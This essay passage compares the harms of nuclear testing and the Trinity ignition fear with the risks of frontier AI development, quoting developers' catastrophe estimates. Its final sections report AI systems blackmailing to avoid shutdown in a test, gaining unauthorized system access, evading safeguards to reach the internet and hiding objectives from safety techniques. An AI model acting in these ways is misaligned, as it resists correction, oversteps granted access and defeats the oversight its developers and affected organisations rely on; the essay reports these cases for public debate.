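On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Physicists had expected a yield of about six megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, according to *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The yield was 15 megatons. The designers had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert, but in the explosion it broke down and supplied extra tritium, which fuses easily.

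The size of the blast was an accident, but the commanders chose to fire that morning even though the last weather briefings had shown some of the winds turning toward inhabited islands to the east. A powder of irradiated coral fell for hours on Rongelap Atoll, where children played in it. The Navy evacuated the islanders about two days later. Many of them developed burns and lost their hair. The powder also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping. All of them fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed his death on hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

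The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, announced that the exposed islanders had no burns and were well. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters at the end of March that they seemed "well and happy" and that the boat must have been well inside the danger area. In 1957 the AEC let the people of Rongelap go home. The doctors who monitored them wrote that their living there would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". In 1985 the islanders left again because they no longer believed the atoll was safe.

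The United States administered the Marshall Islands as a trust territory on behalf of the United Nations. In April 1954 Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but its Trusteeship Council allowed them to continue with more precautions. By 1958 the United States had conducted 67 tests there, with a combined power of more than 7,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). In October 2026 the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that the testing had damaged the health of virtually every Marshallese family. The office asked for reparations, the release of classified records, and an acknowledgment from the UN body that had allowed the tests to continue.

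### What officials knew and what they told people

Weapons scientists had anticipated fallout years before 1954. In the then-secret paper *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, the Los Alamos physicist Frederick Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air.

The government exploded nearly 100 bombs above ground in Nevada during the 1950s. Nearly 30 percent of the debris drifted over towns to the east with about 100,000 inhabitants, according to History News Network's *The Shockingly High Number of Casualties of America's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2016). Residents of St. George, Utah, remembered a pink cloud hanging over them as they worked, and children eating the snow. In a 1957 pamphlet, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told people in the region that their best action was "not to be worried about fall-out". The AEC did warn photographic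 companies, because fallout fogged their film and Kodak had threatened to sue. It did not warn families whose children drank milk from cows that grazed under the cloud, though the milk carried radioactive iodine to the children's thyroids.

Around 22,000 British personnel took part in nuclear tests and radioactive experiments between 1952 and 1967. Hill and Hogg (2026) recount in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* that Ken McGinley, who founded the veterans' association, complained shortly before his death that the Ministry of Defence had always denied that rain fell on the men. Boniface (2026) reports in *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits 'extensive' human radiation experiments* that in July 2026 a two-year official review confirmed that ministers and officials had falsely denied collecting medical data from people at the tests. The ministry says it cannot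 find the results. Her phrase "human radiation experiments" goes further than the false denial shows, since taking blood from exposed men is not the same as exposing them in order to take it. But the denial kept sick men from evidence they needed for pension claims. King (2026) reports in *They knew the harm back then* that by November 2026 the prime minister was expected to set up an independent panel on the alleged concealment.

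### Counting the dead

Nobody can identify most of the people whom testing killed, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. Researchers have therefore estimated the doses people received and multiplied them by the risk per unit of dose, which they know mainly from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation calculated in 1993 that atmospheric testing would eventually give humanity a combined dose of about 30 million person-sieverts, the sum of everyone's individual doses. At the commonly used risk of about 5 percent per sievert, that dose would cause about 1.5 million fatal cancers. A somewhat higher risk figure gives two million or more. In 1991, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War used the same method to estimate 2.4 million deaths, 430,000 of them before 2000.

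The newest estimate comes from the humanitarian organization Norwegian People's Aid, which expects atmospheric tests to cause at least two million extra cancer deaths over time (*Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*). Tilman Ruff, who contributed to its study, expects a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. ATS's *Les essais nucléaires du passé continuent de tuer aujourd'hui* (2026) puts the total at four million or more premature deaths and identifies Ruff as a co-founder of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. He told AFP, in *They poisoned us*, that radiation is much more dangerous than scientists used to think.

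The two million deaths would be spread over a very long period, because bomb neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years. Atmospheric levels doubled in the 1960s, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The UN committee expected only about 7 million of its 30 million person-sieverts to arrive before the year 2200, which at the same 5 percent risk per sievert would mean some 350,000 deaths. Most of the two million are people not yet born, each of whom will receive a tiny dose. Regulators assume that such doses kill in proportion to their size, but nobody can test this directly. The case for deaths from heart disease at these doses is weaker than the case for cancer.

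Estimates for particular places are firmer, and some are lower than public statements suggest. The US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans, with a central estimate of 49,000. Most patients survive thyroid cancer. The institute's researchers later projected only about 170 extra cancers among the roughly 25,000 people who lived in the Marshall Islands during or soon after the tests. But among the 82 people caught on Rongelap and neighboring Ailinginae, they attributed more than half of the expected cancers to fallout. A statement that every Marshallese family has suffered can still be true, because families also lost land, food and homes.

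Some of the people building the bombs made such calculations at the time. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people. In 1961 he urged Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians.

### How the atmospheric tests stopped

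The public learned about fallout largely from the *Lucky Dragon* and from scientists outside the weapons program. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures against testing from thousands of scientists. In St. Louis, volunteers collected children's baby teeth, and researchers found rising levels of strontium-90, a bomb product that settles in bone. These people did not have to wait for manufacturers to fund the research, as the critics of leaded gasoline did.

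The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. No treaty required the pause, and the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. Within two months it had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. The United States also resumed testing. Talks on a complete ban then stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its soil, since an underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake.

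In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which each side could detect from a distance. In his televised address on the treaty, President Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukemia in their blood. He conceded that their number might seem small compared with natural hazards, but said this was not a statistical issue. The head of one of the competing governments thus publicly accepted much of the moral case against atmospheric testing while the competition continued.

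The 1963 treaty only partly refutes the claim that nobody could stop. Both governments continued the race underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than in all the years before. France, which did not sign, tested in the air until 1974, and China until 1980. By 1963 the two leading powers had learned most of what large atmospheric explosions could teach them, so they gave up little by accepting a ban that was easy to verify. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a far more ambitious proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from that failure that cooperation may be risky and that policy is often closer to "muddling through" than to strategy. The 1963 treaty suggests that rivals who distrust each other can agree to give up the part of a race that harms bystanders, provided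 that each can see whether the other complies.

### Apology, compensation and the Soviet threat

Americans who had lived downwind sued the government before Congress compensated them. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah, Bruce Jenkins, found that the government had negligently failed to warn and protect them, and ruled for the plaintiffs in 10 of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed him in 1987 because the law shields the government from lawsuits over policy decisions of this kind, even if officials were negligent.

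The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 offered $50,000 to people who had lived in listed counties downwind of Nevada and later developed listed cancers, and $100,000 to uranium miners. In the act, Congress also apologized on behalf of the nation and acknowledged that the government had put people at risk without their consent "to serve the national security interests of the United States". The program had paid out about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a tax and spending law, doubled the payment to downwinders, and for the first time covered people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of the 1945 test.

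The national security clause suggests that the race softened the verdict. Strauss is less notorious than Midgley, and most people could not name anyone who ran the Nevada tests. Hardly anyone calls the decision to develop nuclear weapons after 1949 a crime in itself. Many people accept that the Soviet danger was real, and that officials who tested in response to it were not pursuing $36 million a year in sales.

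Competition with the Soviet Union excuses some of the conduct much better than the rest. It might justify a test at Bikini, but it does not explain why the commanders went ahead when the winds were turning toward Rongelap, or why the AEC warned Kodak about fallout but did not warn mothers. Fear of the Soviet Union did give officials a motive for the reassuring pamphlets, because alarmed citizens might have closed the Nevada site, but that motive is a poor defense of the deceit. The Marshallese have even less reason to accept the excuse, because they were not a party to the race and the country that tested on their islands had undertaken to look after them.

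The race argument still appeals to people in office, even though condemnation of the old atmospheric tests is now widespread enough that Norwegian People's Aid can routinely ask governments to apologize for them. In late 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States might resume some form of testing because Russia and China were already testing, which both countries deny.

### The fear that the air might burn

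The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Three years earlier, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller had asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Nitrogen nuclei might fuse and heat the surrounding air enough for more of them to fuse, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and the mathematical physicist Emil Konopinski then studied it in more detail at Los Alamos.

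The fullest surviving version of the calculation is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It compares the rate at which fusion in hot air releases energy with the rate at which the air loses it. Most of the loss occurs because fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the transparent air. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction cannot spread.

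Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision led to fusion and that each fusion released 17.7 million electron volts, the most any likely reaction could yield. Even then, the energy lost always exceeded the energy released, by thousands to one at lower temperatures and by about 1.6 to one at the most dangerous temperature, which is billions of degrees. A bomb would also have had to heat a sphere of air about 57 meters in radius to that temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026), a reply to the OpenAI researcher who had invoked this fear in the July petition, puts the Trinity bomb short by a factor of about a hundred million.

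The end of the report is less confident than the calculation. It mentions a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It judges it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In the early 1950s researchers measured the nitrogen reaction with an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data.

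### Three in a million

Many accounts of Trinity include a number for the risk of destroying the world, but they don't all give the same one. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. By her account, he had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

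There are good reasons to doubt the figure altogether. Philip Ball, the article's author, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in his 1956 memoir. Compton gave no odds there. He wrote that nobody must ever build a bomb unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". It is also hard to see where such a number could have come from, because the surviving calculation compares energy gains with losses and yields a safety margin, which can't be directly converted into a probability.

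Compton recalled thinking in 1942 that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. If his recollection is accurate, he believed that even a race against Nazi Germany did not justify this risk. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, though the Americans did not know it. Germany had surrendered by July 1945, and the date of the test depended more on Truman's coming meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

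### Were the physicists reckless?

John LaForge (2025), in *Trinity Bomb Test*, calls the Trinity test the ultimate gamble with all life on earth. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, said that physicists showed only after the test that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, and that "we should do better". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concedes that ignition could not have happened but points out that "those in charge did not know that".

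Häggström quotes the report's call for further work and says that the project went on to Trinity despite it, but the report came a year after the test. Matheny overlooks Bethe's calculation of 1942. But correcting these errors does not wholly clear the physicists. Wellerstein is not sure that the reasoning before Trinity was the same as in the report, and Wiescher and Langanke write that without measurements nobody could have ruled out ignition. In October 1945 Teller, arguing that his proposed hydrogen bomb was safe, wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. His argument gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt.

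Bethe said he had been completely certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The possibility did not cross his mind at the test, where he worried instead that the bomb would fizzle. He said Enrico Fermi's offer to take bets on the end of the world was a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote that his first reaction to the flash was that the atmosphere had caught fire. The physicist Emilio Segrè recalled the same passing thought, according to Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death the destroyer of the worlds* (2025). A moment of terror at an unprecedented explosion is weak evidence of what either man believed beforehand.

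The more interesting criticism accepts that the calculation was good and asks how much anyone should stake on a calculation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the general point with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of a disaster is the chance of it if the argument for safety is sound, weighted by the probability that the argument is sound, plus the chance of it if the argument is flawed, weighted by the probability of a flaw:

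P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument would, if sound, prove disaster impossible. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the risk is still one in a million. With everyone alive at stake, that may be too high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord adds that the physicists who met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 made two major calculations about fusion, one on the atmosphere and one on the hydrogen bomb, and got the second wrong. He denies that such a record was good enough to risk the human future on, though he does not infer that the chance of igniting the air was one in two. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he treats the episode as a case for developers of AI and other new technologies to study, but warns them that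 the parallel is loose.

Castle Bravo seems to support him, since its designers also overlooked a reaction, but the two calculations had different purposes. The men who predicted Bravo's yield wanted the most accurate figure and could err in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately chose assumptions that favored ignition, so most of their mistakes would have made the air look more flammable than it is. This is a strong reply for the nitrogen reaction, but it does not cover the "less simple" burning that they said they could not exclude. In the real case, though, the shortfall in heat was so large that it is hard to imagine what such a process would have been.

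The lack of outside scrutiny is easier to fault than the physics. The question stayed within a secret project, and Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with the civilian authorities. In early 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that arguments for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He worried most that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned that scientists had been cavalier.

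The public learned of the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere when the report was declassified in the 1970s, but there was little outrage. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the alarm in 1975, his colleagues mostly mocked him. The fear is now a well-known anecdote and a plot point in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, and few writers call Trinity an outrage because of it. Atmospheric testing, by contrast, has led to court cases, apologies and payments. The obvious difference is that the fallout killed people and the atmosphere did not burn. The physicists also took the fear seriously enough to calculate the risk and had good grounds for their answer, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission reassured people it had reason to think it was exposing to fallout. Trinity itself dropped fallout on ranches and villages in New Mexico, and the Army neither warned the families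 beforehand nor evacuated them.

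## How far frontier AI development resembles these cases

The AI race most resembles leaded gasoline and atmospheric testing in who bears the risk, and it differs most from the cigarette trade in what the makers say about their product. Harm is the hardest feature to compare, because lead and fallout left traces in blood and baby teeth, while the catastrophe people fear from AI has not happened and may never.

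| | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Atmospheric tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A known poison, with no data on street exposure | Strong evidence of cancer from the 1950s | A known danger of uncertain size | Some builders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more |
| Public statements | Safe, and without a substitute | No proof of harm | No cause for worry | Possibly a threat to humanity |
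| Harm | Lost IQ and early deaths | More than 20 million US deaths since 1964 | Perhaps two million cancer deaths, most still to come | Some hacking, discrimination and deepfakes, but no catastrophe |
| Benefits | Cheap engine power | Pleasure | Military knowledge | Useful products now, and hopes of medical advances |
| Alternatives | Alcohol and benzene blends | Honest selling, or none | Underground tests | Slower development, which depends partly on rivals |
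| Consent | None | Impaired by deceit and youth | None | Users accept the products, but nobody asked the public about the wider risk |

### The developers' own odds

Midgley expected the lead in an average street to be undetectable. By contrast, several of the people who build frontier AI, or who laid its foundations, have said it carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. By 2025 Amodei had given a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in 2023 that he saw a 20 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes both men and cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey,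 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance. Scher and colleagues work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares and argue for a halt, so they had little reason to look for more reassuring estimates.

The newest estimates are no lower. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 percent. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence,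 according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

These figures answer different questions, so averaging them would be a mistake. The survey question assumes machines that surpass people at everything, Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and Bengio's has no time limit. Journalists also blur the differences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is more than he said, since a civilization can go catastrophically wrong and still leave billions of people alive.

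Nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, because there are none. Most of the numbers are one person's overall judgment, and a survey collects many such judgments. A few researchers break the question into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six claims, each on the assumption that those before it were true:

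0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The claims are that by 2070 people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive; that some of these systems will seek power in harmful ways; that this will end with humanity permanently losing control; and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith soon raised his overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10. His method lets two people see where they disagree, but each factor is still a judgment, and doubling the 0.40 for the difficulty of building safe systems doubles the answer.

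Researchers who estimate deaths from lead or fallout start from measured doses. The physicists who feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere had no measurement of that reaction, but they could assume the worst about every unknown and still show that the air would not burn. AI developers have no comparable argument that superintelligence would be safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

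In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks a fixed probability is the wrong way to describe the risk. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that good choices can make it "very small". The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's view is more hopeful than comparing AI development to a roll of the dice, but it also makes the companies more responsible, because it implies that they can reduce the risk.

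Even a heavily discounted estimate of the risk matters with this many lives at stake. If the chance of AI killing everyone were 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, the expected toll among eight billion people would be eight million, about twice the highest estimate of premature deaths from nuclear testing. Some people think such estimates are worthless. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. But later generations would not need to show that the developers' odds were correct in order to judge them. An executive who believes there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and carries on is more to blame than one who looked carefully and found no danger.

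### Announcing the danger

In October 2026 Anthropic published its IPO prospectus. The risk section fills 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company conceded that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safety measures. By contrast, the tobacco companies told the public in 1954 that they believed their products were not injurious to health.

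On a favorable reading, this openness means AI development lacks the worst element of the tobacco case, which was deceit. Judge Kessler condemned the cigarette companies for fraud, and their deceit helped delay regulation for decades. AI developers have given their critics material to use against them, whereas critics of leaded gasoline in 1925 could not quote Kettering on the dangers of lead. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's warning when he called for a pause, and in September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily stop advanced AI development.

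On the hostile reading, the companies' own warnings make their recklessness plainer. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that Anthropic looks better because it is compared with other AI companies. They say nobody in a normal industry would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admits that it endangers billions of lives. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

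Both readings can be right, because disclosing a risk is a defense against the charge of deceit but not against the charge of imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. An investor who reads the prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but a catastrophe would affect everyone else whether or not they had read it.

The candor also has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Amodei told Congress to think of AI models as powerful machines like cars or airplanes, which can be lethal if badly designed. They find the comparison disingenuous from someone who sees a 10 to 25 percent chance of a disaster for civilization. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. A company going public also has a legal motive for listing risks, because investors who lose money find it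 harder to sue over a danger the prospectus disclosed.

A more radical objection is that the warnings are an industry strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinizes automated decision-making. He starts from a 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel, where tobacco executives chose to call for more research instead of directly fighting the findings on smoking. He argues that AI executives draw attention to speculative threats instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. European politicians were then negotiating a law about documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating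 the companies' language about extinction, and a few months later, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the law.

Kayser-Bril has no document like the tobacco memoranda, and he thinks it unlikely that the executives planned this in a secret meeting. His timeline is consistent with a strategy, but also with sincere alarm that happened to be convenient. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in funding 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. Warnings that a technology could end civilization can attract investors because they imply that it is very powerful.

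The theory explains 2023 better than 2026. Bengio and Hinton have no frontier model to sell, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. If the executives only wanted to distract legislators, the tactic has worked badly, since legislators now propose to ban their main product. A fairer test is whether the companies support binding rules against the risks they describe, and their record is mixed. Amodei has asked Congress for mandatory testing and audits and wants states to remain free to go further. But the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they publicly support, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts and other states.

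If Kayser-Bril is right, the companies resemble the tobacco industry more closely, because they would have misled the public by exaggerating one hazard to hide others. Later generations would condemn them for the harms they distracted people from.

### Measured harm and feared harm

McFarland and colleagues could estimate the damage from leaded gasoline because thousands of American children had given blood samples, and Doll and Hill could count deaths among smokers. The measurable harms from AI are real but so far much smaller. They include crime, as well as the discrimination and deepfakes that worry Kayser-Bril. CBS News reported in November 2025 that hackers whom Anthropic believed to be backed by China had used its model Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Few people would compare these harms with 20 million deaths, and people who predict that the race will be condemned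 have other harms in mind.

Lead and tobacco also did harm in normal use. Every gallon of leaded gasoline and every pack of cigarettes added a little, so critics could point to damage already done and predict more. The feared AI catastrophe would be a single event or a rapid chain of events. If the danger grows with the systems' abilities, years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety, because we can learn little about models that could take over by observing models that cannot. In this respect, the feared AI catastrophe is more like the ignition of the atmosphere that some feared from the Trinity test than like fallout.

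The comparison with Trinity isn't exact either, since AI has produced warnings on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, which Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes the incident easy to dismiss. But he thinks a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one of the few predictions in the debate that people can check soon, although a pause or better security might prevent the event without showing that he was wrong.

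### Benefits, alternatives and consent

Defenders of leaded gasoline called motor fuel essential to civilization. Amodei makes a larger claim for AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People already benefit a good deal from current systems, and about 300,000 businesses were using Claude in late 2025. But neither the promised cures nor the feared catastrophe has happened, so a critic or executive who dismisses one as speculation should be equally skeptical of the other.

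Racing has to be justified by the benefit of having AI sooner, not the benefit of having it at all. A cure that arrives two years earlier would save people who would have died in those two years, which is a serious argument against delay. Amodei feels this argument personally but still concludes that the companies must slow the pace. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

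Midgley and Kettering publicly denied that there were alternatives to leaded gasoline, although Midgley had driven a car fueled by one. AI companies don't deny that slower development is possible. They say that slowing down works only if others do too, and this argument has some merit. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, approve and monitor smaller ones, and track the chips. They admit that this would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

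Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its precautions to compete for staff and customers. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one over safety and one over building more powerful AI, and that this is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Yudkowsky and Soares say a company that feels forced to go on should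 be begging world leaders to stop the race. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits, but neither was asking for a stop.

On consent, AI resembles lead and fallout much more than cigarettes. A business that buys Claude accepts the product's ordinary risks, much as a driver in 1925 chose to buy Ethyl, but neither buyer can consent for the neighbors. Elected governments can consent for their citizens to some extent, and the American government has chosen not to stop the companies. It cannot consent for the other 95 percent or so of the world's people, whose position roughly resembles that of the Marshallese petitioners of 1954, except that they have not lost their homes. Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. He also called AI an experiment on which Anthropic was trying to put guardrails. Medical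 researchers generally need their subjects' consent before an experiment, even one with safeguards.

### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

Later generations will probably judge the companies more by what they did once their own systems began to misbehave than by what they wrote. The early signs came from laboratory tests. In one that CBS News described in 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a fictional company's email. When Claude found messages about its impending shutdown, it threatened to expose an employee's affair. Anthropic says that almost all the popular models from other companies did the same, and that Claude stopped after Anthropic made changes.

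By 2026 the incidents involved real victims. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that in one case a model obtained an administrator's powers, changed settings and saw someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI model evaded internal safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and that the company paused training of its most powerful models.

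AI companies have both strengthened and weakened their safety promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. This is a clear case of racing, because a company whose caution depends on its lead is less careful than it would be without rivals.

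In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called it "reckless" to build AI too fast. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, firms and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with some outside evaluators. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will not limit its pace on its own and that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI.

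On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to at least January. He wrote that the delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and was not a response to any incident. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued.

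Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Häggström, the critic of the Trinity physicists, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström says the 14-day figure showed him that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

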